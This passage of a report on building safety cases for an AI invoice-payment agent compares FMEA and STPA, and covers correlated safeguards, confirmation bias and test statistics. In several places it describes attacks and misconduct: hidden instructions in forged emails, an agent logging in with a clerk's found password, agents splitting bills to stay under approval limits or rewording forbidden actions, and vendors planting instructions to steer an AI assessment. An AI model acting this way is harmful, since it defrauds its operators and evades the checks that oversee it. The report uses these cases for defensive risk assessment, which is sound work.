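The claim that the safeguards work does not hold if one failure can disable the safeguard against another. The bank-details check protects row A because the agent cannot edit the record of suppliers' accounts. But in row D the agent finds somebody else's password, and if it belongs to a clerk who maintains that record, the agent can use it to edit the record. This is easy to overlook in a worksheet because each row has its own safeguards and scores. The company could respond by requiring a second person to confirm every change to the record.

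The claim that the remaining risk is acceptable holds unless many small risks add up to a large one. An occurrence score of 2, which means 0.8 failures a year for this company, might be tolerable in a single row, but a worksheet with 50 such rows implies 40 failures a year.

The claim about the current version holds unless the developer has changed the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that companies often rely on models that outside developers can update without their approval. Unlike an aircraft maker, which can freeze its software after certification, these companies can't freeze the model. The invoice company could ask for a contract term requiring notice of model changes and run the same test invoices every day, which might reveal an unannounced change.

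Gohar and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for recording a defeater. The record should include how it was found, which version of the system it concerns, who contributed and what risk remains after the response. It should also include challenges that the team rejected and the reasons for rejecting them, because rejected challenges can be as informative as accepted ones. They have applied the format to two example systems but have not yet studied how well it works for users.

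A safety case can still be useful when it has unresolved defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 defeaters for a draft case about a coding agent, nearly all unresolved, and treats each as a sign of where the case needs more evidence or argument. A finished case that lists no defeaters should probably worry a reviewer more, since it suggests that nobody looked for them.

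### Safeguards that fail together

Many safety cases depend on several safeguards in a row. Lee and colleagues call this a barrier argument, and give the example of human reviewers who provide a second barrier if an automated filter fails. The argument assumes that the safeguards are independent, so that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. The chance that an error gets past two checks is

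P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second check misses 10% of the errors that got past the first, so 1% of all errors get past both. If the second check misses half of the errors that got past the first, 5% of all errors get past both. If the two checks always miss the same errors, 10% get past both and the second check adds nothing.

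Row A's original score implied about eight payments a year to altered bank details. Two checks with unrelated misses would let one through about every 12 years. If 5% of the errors got past both checks, it would be one every two and a half years, and at 10%, one every 15 months. Each check misses 10% of errors in all these cases, so the company can't tell the cases apart by testing the checks separately. It has to collect the errors that got past the first check and run the second on those. This takes a lot of testing, because 1,000 trial errors would leave only about 100 for the second check.

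When the same model does both checks, their misses are probably related. Suppose the company asks the model that processes the invoices to review each payment before releasing it. The reviewer has the same training and may read the same email, so a forged notice that deceived it the first time will probably deceive it again. A fraudster can also write the hidden instruction to target the reviewer. A model from another developer might make different mistakes, but text written by the fraudster could still mislead it.

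Ordinary software that compares account numbers is a better second check because it does not read the email. But one forged notice could get past both the agent and the check if the clerk who updates the supplier record also believed it. The team therefore needs to trace where each safeguard gets its information, as well as who or what operates it. A clerk who phones the supplier on the number in the original contract would not be relying on the notice.

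Barrett and colleagues include a possible shared failure mode among their open defeaters and rate it highly severe. They raise a similar doubt about the evidence for two of the claims they examined, both about what a model cannot do. These claims rest on the same testing method, so a flaw in the method would weaken both.

### Gaps in AI safety cases

Safety cases for advanced AI models often lack the systematic search for hazards that a worksheet records. Feakins and colleagues observe that safety engineers always begin by defining the system and its setting and identifying the hazards. AI safety cases instead tend to focus on a few feared capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. Feakins and colleagues think it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should look for. They suggest that developers keep a hazard log, a running list of hazards to reduce, and note that AI companies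 already publish tests and risk documentation that would help fill one.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a template in which evidence supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it used test results to support the claim "the safeguards work" without explaining why the test emails resemble those that criminals send. Feakins and colleagues' sample argument covers only two hazards, which they chose from many as illustrations. An invoice agent is easier to assess than a general-purpose model, because it has few enough functions for a team to go through one by one.

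Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, collected up to August 2025, and classified the claims, arguments and evidence in safety cases. A claim may assert safety outright, compare the system's safety with another's, limit safety to stated conditions, or rest on something the system cannot do. Arguments include layers of safeguards, comparisons, risk estimates, explanations of what causes failures, and compliance with standards. Evidence ranges from tests and field data to expert judgment and mathematical proof. The categories overlap by design. The invoice agent's top claim is limited to stated conditions, and its argument combines risk estimates with layers of safeguards. Its worksheet is mostly expert judgment, which the review recognises as evidence when test data are incomplete.

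The classification also separates claims about a model's behaviour from claims about the controls around it. The company might say that the agent never pays more than €5,000 without approval because the model follows its instructions, or because the payment software blocks larger payments. An engineer can inspect the block, but the only practical evidence of whether the model follows its instructions is how it behaves in tests and in use.

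Most of the cases in the review support a conditional claim with tests, and Lee and colleagues found recurring weaknesses in these cases. Many claim that a system is no worse than another without establishing how safe the other one is. The invoice company would do this if it claimed that the agent makes no more mistakes than its clerks did but had never counted the clerks' mistakes. Many cases also omit basic information about their evidence, such as how recent or independent it is. At most about a tenth of the studies link claims to monitoring after release.

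### The dispute over confirmation bias

Critics have a more basic complaint, that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will usually manage it. The most prominent critic is probably Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and a leading advocate of STPA. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that there is always a way to make the case for safety, whether or not the system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, people whose goal is to prove safety will concentrate on evidence that supports it and interpret the rest to fit. Leveson sees almost no evidence that safety cases are effective and thinks regulators should not base certification on them. She would rather have engineers identify the limits a system must respect and design it to enforce them. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing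 that a safety case free of this bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce.

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt applies the objection to the most advanced AI models. Greenblatt expects that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will distort their thinking, especially at a company that would probably go ahead even without a good case. Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish a risk report that compiles the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. Outside experts would review the report, which would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

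One objection is that this asks too little of developers. If they don't have to prove that a model is safe, the public may treat a lack of evidence of danger as permission to proceed, and companies can avoid looking for such evidence. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. But he thinks that in practice they would write bad safety cases, and that pointing this out would not be enough to stop them. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others could criticise it.

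Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, dismiss criticisms that assume developers write a safety case only at the end of a project, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They add that one could ask of any safety activity whether it works. In a 2014 mailing-list post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Peter Ladkin reports no sign of systematic bias among the safety-case assessors he knows. He also knows companies that present the same case for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety-case assessors. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the quality of the assessors matters more than the name of the procedure.

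Hawkins proposes changing how people write the case. After each step in the argument, the team looks for challenges and treats the claim as a proposal that may be false. Independent reviewers then examine the result. Hawkins's insulin pump example shows how the method works but not whether it reduces bias. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes a practical benefit of writing a case for current models. His team had already written detailed cases for hypothetical future models, but this one forced it to find out which security measures and evidence it actually had. He says that this usefully changed the team's focus.

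A failure-mode assessment partly avoids this bias because the team starts by asking how the system can fail, but the bias can return when they score the rows or decide what to leave out. Barrett and colleagues suggest questions for reviewers to ask when a case seems too neat, such as whether it excludes awkward facts or makes sense only because the team drew the system's boundary narrowly. The invoice case, for example, would look tidier if the team left out the clerk who updates the bank details.

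Greenblatt's objection also seems weaker for this company than for a developer of advanced models, because it assumes the developer will go ahead whatever the safety case shows. The invoice company could leave the work with its clerks, so a poor safety case might well change its decision. The objection applies more strongly to a vendor that writes the case to sell the agent.

AI tools create a further problem for reviewers because they can generate a coherent safety case without anyone understanding it. Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system. They propose that the decision-maker should be able to explain the case in their own words, predict how it would change if the system changed, and list what they do not understand. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them.

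### The missing safety case for the model

A company that builds an agent on another company's model has to argue that the system is safe without being able to inspect its main component. Barrett and colleagues studied this problem through role play. Over 12 weeks, a team of four considered RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The team hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, in which DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming.

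That case was of little use to a customer. It covered only use within Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which does not come with the model. Barrett and colleagues interpreted its threshold for severe harm as more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep any losses below $10 million. The case also had unresolved defeaters. The team eventually stopped asking whether to deploy the agent and asked instead whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

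Barrett and colleagues conclude that developers of the most advanced models do not provide a safety case for the model itself, and that customers would benefit from one they could include in their own safety cases. This conclusion comes from a role-played trial, not a survey of developers or their customers. They recommend that developers state the conditions under which their claims hold, describe the model's known failure modes, and publish test results for an identified version. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already state such conditions.

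With that information, the invoice company could base row A's occurrence score partly on how often the model follows instructions hidden in text, and would know when a new version made the figure out of date. Otherwise, every company that builds on the model has to estimate the rate from its own tests.

Developers might struggle to provide a full safety case even if they wanted to. Barrett and colleagues expect that arguments based on a model's inability to cause harm will stop working for the most capable systems, and they know of no safety case that argues a model is safe in any setting because its aims are good. But the invoice company does not need a full safety case, and a reliable failure rate under stated conditions would improve its worksheet.

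## What theory and controlled studies say about completeness and repeatability

A safety argument that works by elimination fails if the team has overlooked an important failure, and FMEA may be badly suited to finding failures in software. The method looks for parts or functions that fail. Leveson, who began developing STPA in 2004, argues that most accidents in complex software systems start with unsafe interactions between parts that are each working "as designed", in the words of *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). The invoice agent would cause such an accident if it paid every bill promptly and left too little for wages.

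### STPA applied to one action

In an STPA, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes it, the team first lists the losses that matter to the people affected. For the invoice company, these include stolen money, a supplier who stops delivering, and staff without wages. The team then lists the hazards that could lead to each loss. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than most standards do, as a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. One example is "The account holds less than the next payroll". Reversing it gives the constraint that the account must always cover the next payroll.

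In the second step, the team draws the system as a set of control loops. Each loop has a controller, a process that it controls, commands going down and feedback coming up. The agent commands the payment system, which reports whether each payment went through. The clerk controls the agent by approving or refusing payments above €5,000, and managers control both through instructions and limits. The drawing can already reveal a gap, for example, that the agent's only feedback is whether each payment succeeded, so it has no information about how much money is left or when wages are due.

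The third step is to look for unsafe versions of each command. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, quote four kinds from the handbook by Leveson and John Thomas. For the invoice agent's command "release payment", the four kinds might look like this.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example for "release payment" | Result |
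|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves a genuine invoice unpaid after its due date | The supplier stops delivering |
| Wrongly given | The agent releases a payment to altered bank details, or pays the same invoice twice | A criminal or the supplier has money the company did not owe them |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays suppliers before the company has paid its staff | The staff go without wages |
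| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops halfway through the month's invoices after an error, or keeps paying instalments after a contract ends | Suppliers are unpaid, or the company pays for nothing |

The "wrongly given" line repeats rows A and B of the FMEA worksheet. The timing line adds the wages problem, which none of the four worksheet rows covers. The last line doesn't fit a single payment well, because a payment is over in a moment. A team could reasonably mark it as not applicable unless the agent pays in batches or instalments.

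In the fourth step, the team works out why each unsafe command might occur and how a correct command could still end in a loss. Row C is an example of the latter, since the agent gives the right command, the payment system fails to carry it out, and the agent misreads the reply. The wages problem arises because the instructions call for prompt payment and the agent has no information about the balance. The payment software could therefore refuse any release that would leave too little for the next payroll. Hong and colleagues would have the team add this control to the drawing and repeat the analysis, because a refusal can also be wrong or late.

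STPA takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that even a small system with 20 commands could require a team to analyse 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. STPA can also miss failures that matter for agents, because the team analyses the commands it has drawn, and hardly anybody would draw "log in with a clerk's password" (row D). An FMEA team that lists the agent's limits as functions, including "use only its own credentials", is more likely to find this failure.

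### Why failures of a learned system are hard to list

Engineers usually analyse parts that have a specification. A valve should open at a certain pressure, so an engineer can list the ways it might fail to. The language model in the invoice agent has billions of internal numbers, set by training, and nobody has specified what any group of them should do, so an assessor can only treat the model as a single part. Hong and colleagues call it an unreliable component that may ignore instructions or invent facts, and they look for safeguards elsewhere in the system.

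Assessment is also difficult because small changes in input can alter a model's behaviour. Engineers normally rely on continuity, where a slightly heavier load bends a beam only slightly more. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues that generative models lack this property because they are so sensitive to context. An invoice agent that rejects a forged notice might accept the same notice with a friendlier first line. The row "follows an instruction hidden in an email" in a failure-mode table therefore covers an unlimited number of possible emails.

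The range of actions is also open-ended. Engineers can check a simple rule-based agent by going through every situation it can be in and the action it would take, but they cannot do this for an agent that writes its own plans. Bellay and colleagues describe two ways such an agent can get past a rule. It can combine several harmless steps into a harmful whole, as when the invoice agent splits a bill to stay below the approval limit. Or it can reject a forbidden action at first, then reword it several times until it no longer recognises the action as forbidden. Their position paper includes no experiments, and newer models may well be steadier than those of early 2025, but a more capable model can also carry out more kinds of plan.

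An incomplete list does particular damage to a numerical estimate of risk. Such an estimate multiplies the yearly frequency *f* of each event by its cost *c* and adds the results:

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

An event that nobody listed adds nothing to the total, however likely or severe it is. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider this kind of analysis impractical for systems built on language models, especially when attackers adapt to the defences. They point to more than 100 strategies from other fields that do not require a full list, such as safety margins and systems that hand over to a person when something unusual happens. A daily cap on the agent's payments would work this way, because it limits the loss whatever the cause. Gutfraind and Bier still include failure mode analysis and Leveson's accident model among their strategies, so they object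 to treating the list as complete.

### FMEA by function

A defender of FMEA could reply that the method no longer has to go part by part. The invoice team listed functions, so it can ask whether a payment comes too early as easily as whether it goes to the wrong account. Engineers have also adapted FMEA to software. Software components often behave incorrectly rather than break down, as Sulaman, Beer and colleagues note in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017).

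Sulaman and colleagues compared the steps of FMEA and STPA and found the methods more similar than the dispute suggests. Listing functions in an FMEA serves much the same purpose as listing commands in an STPA. The FMEA step that identifies failure modes, causes and effects covers two steps of an STPA, and both methods end with countermeasures. The main difference is that STPA has no step for scoring risk.

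A company could therefore use STPA to look for bad interactions and then score them in an FMEA worksheet. The reply still does not fully answer Leveson's objection. The invoice team could have asked whether a payment comes "too early", but the answer depends on payroll, which is outside the boundary the team drew. Drawing the feedback loops makes it more likely that somebody notices this dependence.

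### Two hospital teams and one process

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives some direct evidence of how much a competent team finds. In 2009, the study recruited staff from several professions at two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. A team at each hospital carried out an FMEA of the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into the same five main steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The severity, detection and risk priority scores also differed markedly, so the two hospitals would have tackled different problems first.

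The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it found the same share of all the failures, its own 50 were 34% of the total, which would be about 147. Together the teams listed 83, so both would have missed about 64. This assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. Teams probably tend to notice the same obvious failures, which would make the true total higher. The true total would be lower if the teams described the same failure in different words and nobody matched the two. An invoice company could make the same estimate cheaply by having two groups work separately and comparing their lists before merging them.

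Shebl and colleagues also checked the lists against the trust's incident reports. Over three years, staff had filed 22 relevant reports about the two drugs, and 13 (59%) described types of failure that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven concerned missed doses and two concerned prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. Staff reported missed doses more often than any other failure, but neither team had listed them, perhaps because they were too familiar to mention. Similarly, a team assessing the invoice agent could overlook bills that the agent never pays while concentrating on criminals.

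The scores did not match the reports either. The teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month, whereas staff who reported similar incidents expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have been right, because staff report only a fraction of incidents. In one comparison cited by Shebl and colleagues, a reporting system caught about 6% of the harmful events found by a review of patient records. At that rate, one report a year would mean about 17 events a year. But under-reporting cannot explain the missed doses, since staff did report them.

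These numbers are small, and only three of the 56 other professionals the researchers asked to comment on the lists replied. One consultant pointed out that the teams had left out checks for allergies and the recording of patients' weight and age. Shebl and colleagues still think FMEA helps staff to understand a process, but they advise hospitals not to rely on it alone. They recommend that teams consult audits and incident reports as well as their own experience. They also see little need for scores, because a team can end up trying to lower a number instead of trying to protect patients.

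### Does another method find more?

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared FMEA and STPA with fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. They trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart and divided them into three groups of seven. The groups analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system, and had two hours per task. The students wrote safety requirements stating what the software must do or avoid.

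| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all listed requirements | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63.3% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The students listed about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, and STPA took them about a quarter longer. Both differences were statistically significant. The students found the methods equally easy to understand and use.

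Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's "recall" figures measure how much each method contributed to the combined list of requirements, not how complete its own list was. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if no two methods ever produced the same requirement or if the total counted duplicates separately. Nobody had a list of the true requirements, so STPA's 44.3% does not mean that the students missed the other 55.7%. Each average also rests on only three group reports, and most of the students were new to safety analysis.

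Sulaman and colleagues used experienced analysts. They observe that earlier comparisons favouring STPA came from people who had developed the method or helped to do so. In one of these, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA found every cause of loss that the older methods found, and some others. Sulaman and colleagues chose a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA, and a second, who had not seen the results, then applied FMEA to the same documents.

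The FMEA identified 21 hazards and the STPA 22, in about the same time. Sulaman and colleagues count 30 distinct hazards, with 13 found by both methods, 9 only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA. These counts depend on how finely each analyst divided the hazards. In the paper's detailed comparison, two broad STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so 11 STPA hazards match 13 FMEA hazards and the other 11 are unique to STPA.

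The results only partly support Leveson's theory. About 18% of the hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components, compared with none of those that only FMEA found. STPA also gave more detailed causes. But FMEA found many software errors, which some STPA advocates had said it could not do. The FMEA also listed the only deliberate attack on either list, an intruder posing as a measuring device, but the analyst considered it so unlikely that it had the lowest RPN on the sheet.

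A different person carried out each analysis, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years' experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had about five years in research. They shared at least half of their hazards despite using different methods, whereas the hospital teams shared about a third of their failures using the same method. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but it seems possible that a second team adds as much as a second method. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complemented each other, since neither found everything on the combined list.

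### From antibiotics and brakes to agents

None of these experiments concerned an AI agent. The hospital teams knew their process from daily work and still left out missed doses. A company that has just bought an invoice agent has much less experience to draw on. The car system had a diagram showing which component sends which signal, whereas an agent chooses many of its own steps. None of the researchers repeated an analysis after the system had changed, as the company would have to do whenever its supplier replaced the model, and none measured whether a longer list led to fewer accidents.

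An agent would be easier to study in one respect. Shebl and colleagues had to rely on what staff chose to report, but the invoice company could log everything the agent does. Someone could trace a few hundred randomly chosen invoices from the first email to the bank statement, and any error of a kind missing from the worksheet would be a failure the team had overlooked. With several worksheets for the same agent, the company could also compare teams and methods this way. The checker would need the suppliers' real bank details, and a few hundred invoices would be far too few to reveal a failure as rare as the one in row D.

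### Language models as analysts and reviewers

Because these analyses take so long, researchers have tried having language models draft them. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and a list of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. In earlier studies with older models, at most about half of the output was correct.

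The result for loss scenarios is weaker than it looks. The list of hazards included some from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios referred to these. One described a satellite that cannot collect scientific data, although the system being analysed was an aircraft's brakes. The judges still marked all 22 as correct and useful. Excluding them leaves 27 of the 50 with that rating. The example also came from the published STPA handbook, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge. Most importantly, the judges checked only what the model had written and did not count the unsafe control actions it had missed, so the study provides no evidence about completeness.

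In another test, Raeisdanaei and colleagues had the model decide which hazards in the handbook could lead to which losses. It found every link that the handbook gives and proposed others, including one that the experts had missed, between a bystander's exposure to radiation and physical injury. This suggests that a model could usefully check a worksheet that people have already written.

In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) had language models fill in FMEA worksheets from diagrams of car systems. The models identified signals and classified components with 92% accuracy. Their severity, occurrence and detection scores were 70% to 90% accurate against an expert-validated answer key. The 92% measures how well the models read a diagram, not how many failures they found. The accuracy of the scores is also hard to interpret,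 because the two hospital teams disagreed so much about theirs. The models could not reliably devise new ways of detecting a failure, which an invoice company would need for row A.

The number of items a model produces is a poor guide to completeness. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse a simple hiking-trail recommendation app. For 20 groups of stakeholders, they arrived at 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then merged them into 50 under human supervision, and the researchers designed controls for three. Most of the work had moved from writing hazards to choosing among them. The researchers say they would not have thought of some of the hazards, such as recommending a trail during dangerous conditions, but they did not compare the list with one made by experts.

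Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that prevents one kind of omission. A language model lists the system's commands, and the software creates four slots for each, one for each way the command can be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. However, the software cannot create slots for a command that the model leaves off the list.

The tool's results also show that repeatability is hard to measure. With models from five vendors, it produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. An early version reported total disagreement between models that had merely given the same controllers different names. Tetteh and colleagues then matched items by shared words, but matching them by meaning raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. The overlap between the hospital teams would also depend on how the researchers matched the failures.

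Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. They found that it might cite a safety standard that does not exist, or keep no record of which model wrote an analysis. Someone could also tamper with the description of a system to steer the analysis, the same weakness as in row A. A vendor could hide instructions in the documents it supplies about its agent, and the customer's model might then write a reassuring assessment.

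They turned these findings into 29 principles, then tested how many the tool would rediscover by analysing its own design. A pair of strong models recovered 26 and a weaker pair recovered 15, so the older results with GPT-4o probably understate what current models can do. But the software counted a principle as recovered if certain words appeared in the text, which does not establish that the analysis was sound. An earlier jump to 100% coverage disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under fixed settings.

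Language models can also review finished safety cases, which would be useful because the documents are so long. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note that the case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of such long files may check the presentation and barely examine the argument. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and had four models apply them to cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. Most of the models reviewed the cases fairly well, and DeepSeek-R1 performed best. But some comments were too general to help the case's writers, and others were invented. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers still have to correct and refine the results.

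## Test results as evidence for each failure mode

The two hospital teams scored the same process very differently, and neither could show that its numbers were right. A team assessing an agent can do better, because it can provoke most of the failures on its worksheet and count how often they happen. The invoice team can replace its guess that one invoice in 15,000 is paid to altered bank details (row A) with a measured rate, and it can test whether the new check in the payment software stops such payments.

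### A test for each row

Each test needs a triggering condition, a number of runs, a definition of failure and a record of whether the safeguard caught the problem. For row A, the trigger is an email that gives false bank details for a real supplier, in a forged notice or in an instruction hidden in an invoice. The team runs the whole agent, with its usual model, instructions and tools, on a copy of the payment system that moves no money. A run fails if the software releases a payment to the false account. If the agent tries to pay that account and the check holds the payment, the team records an attempt and a catch. The team can then report both how often the agent tries to pay the false account and how often the payment would go through, which avoids disputes over what the occurrence score means.

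| Row | Trigger | Failure | What the safeguard should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An email gives false bank details for a real supplier | The software releases a payment to the false account | The payment software holds the payment |
| B | A reminder arrives with a copy of an invoice that the agent has already paid | A second payment goes out | The accounting software flags the repeated invoice number |
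| C | The payment system rejects a payment with an unclear error message | The agent records the invoice as paid | The clerk notices that the bank statement disagrees |
| D | A task runs into a block, and an old email contains a dummy password | The agent enters the password anywhere | An alarm goes off when anyone uses the dummy password |

The copies in row B should include bad scans, because the accounting software can flag a repeated number only if the agent reads it the same way both times. The safeguard in row C is a clerk, so the team has to slip false reports into the clerk's ordinary work and count how many the clerk finds. In row D, the attempt counts as a failure because a real password might have worked. All four tests also need ordinary emails, including genuine changes of bank details, or an agent that refuses everything will get a perfect score.

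The team should empty the agent's memory between runs, because false details from the first email could otherwise affect all the later runs. It should also decide the number of runs and define failure before testing starts. People who have already seen the results can easily persuade themselves that an awkward failure doesn't count, or stop testing as soon as the figures look good.

### How many runs are enough

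Suppose the agent passes every run. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. The bound means that if the true failure rate were any higher, a test of this size would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

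After 300 clean runs on ordinary invoices, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The company pays 10,000 invoices a month, so this result is compatible with up to 100 bad payments a month. To support a rate of one in 10,000, or one bad payment a month, the team needs about 30,000 clean runs, which is three months of invoices. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same formula to a failure rate of one in a billion and gets three billion runs.

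Published safety tests are often too small to support the claims people want to base on them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts that researchers use to provoke harmful answers. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but the largest has only 2,100, short of the roughly 3,000 needed for 0.1%. If a model gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, a test with 313 prompts would still find no harmful answers 73% of the time. The paper recommends that when a test finds no harmful answers, developers also publish the upper bound on the failure rate.

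When some runs fail, the upper bound on the failure rate rises by more than the observed rate does. Three failures in 1,000 runs give an observed rate of 0.3% but an upper bound near 0.8%.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after 1,000 runs | Runs needed to support a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 475 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 775 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1,700 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control programs that learn by trial and error, gives similar figures for a looser standard. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 45 runs if none fail, or 77 if one does.

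The team's guess for row B is one double payment in 80 invoices, and 240 runs without a double payment would be enough to support it. But even if the agent made double payments half as often as the team thinks, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 240 runs without one. A team should therefore plan for some failures when deciding how many tests to run.

### From counts to scores

For the rarer failures, ordinary invoices are an impossibly slow test. Row A's guess would take 45,000 clean runs and row D's would take 450,000, which is nearly four years of invoices. Testing with triggers is much faster, because every run contains the situation that matters. The team then has to multiply:

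failures per year = triggers per year × failure rate per trigger.

Suppose the company receives 20 emails a month with false bank details, or 240 a year. The team writes 1,000 different emails of this kind and runs the agent on each. The agent tries to pay the false account 40 times. The check holds 37 of those payments and releases three, all meant for new suppliers whose accounts were not in the separate record.

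With three failures in 1,000, the rate per trigger could be as high as 0.8%, which would mean almost two wrong payments a year, or about one in 65,000 invoices. On the team's scale, an occurrence score of 2 means one in 150,000, so the result supports only a 3. Row A's score is then 9×3×3=81, not the 54 the team claimed when it added the check.

The engineers can correct the check so that it also holds payments when there is no account on record. The team must then repeat all 1,000 runs, because the corrected system is a different one. It can't delete the three failures and report 997 clean runs. If the new test is clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 0.7 wrong payments a year. That is about one invoice in 167,000, which supports a score of 2. The score depends equally on the estimate of 20 false emails a month, and would go back to 3 if there were 40.

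The result for the check itself is weaker. It released three of the 40 wrong payments that reached it, and with so few cases its true miss rate could be as high as 18%. The team can easily get a more precise estimate by sending thousands of wrong account numbers to the payment software without running the model.

Proof can also reduce the number of test runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes proving that a program is correct for most inputs and testing only the rest. Suppose engineers can prove that the check never releases a payment to an account that differs from the record. Suppose also that only recent records are doubtful, and that these account for 2% of payments. To support a claim of at most one wrong payment in 10,000 overall, the team needs to show a failure rate of at most 0.5% within that 2%. This takes 600 clean runs on those payments instead of 30,000 across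 all payments.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes independent runs, and running the same 30 emails ten times each does not produce 300 independent runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates two kinds of variation that a single success rate combines: an agent may do the same task differently from one run to the next, and some tasks are harder than others. Repeated runs measure the first kind and give almost no information about emails the team never wrote.

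*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of single attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row about once in 50,000 tries. The paper estimates the actual chance at 47%. GPT-6 Astra evidently gets some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 18%. A vendor's demonstration is usually a single successful run, so it can't show which of these patterns an agent follows.

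There is a standard correction. If a team runs each email k times and the results for the same email have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten runs per email and a correlation of 0.8, the 300 runs are worth about 37, and the upper bound is 8% instead of 1%. So the team should usually spend its budget on more emails. It still needs some repeats. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small and by now old model, on prompts it ought to refuse. A single run gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt, but it measures agreement with the majority, which is too lenient a standard for payments. An email that deceives the agent once in 20 tries is a problem even though the majority verdict is "safe".

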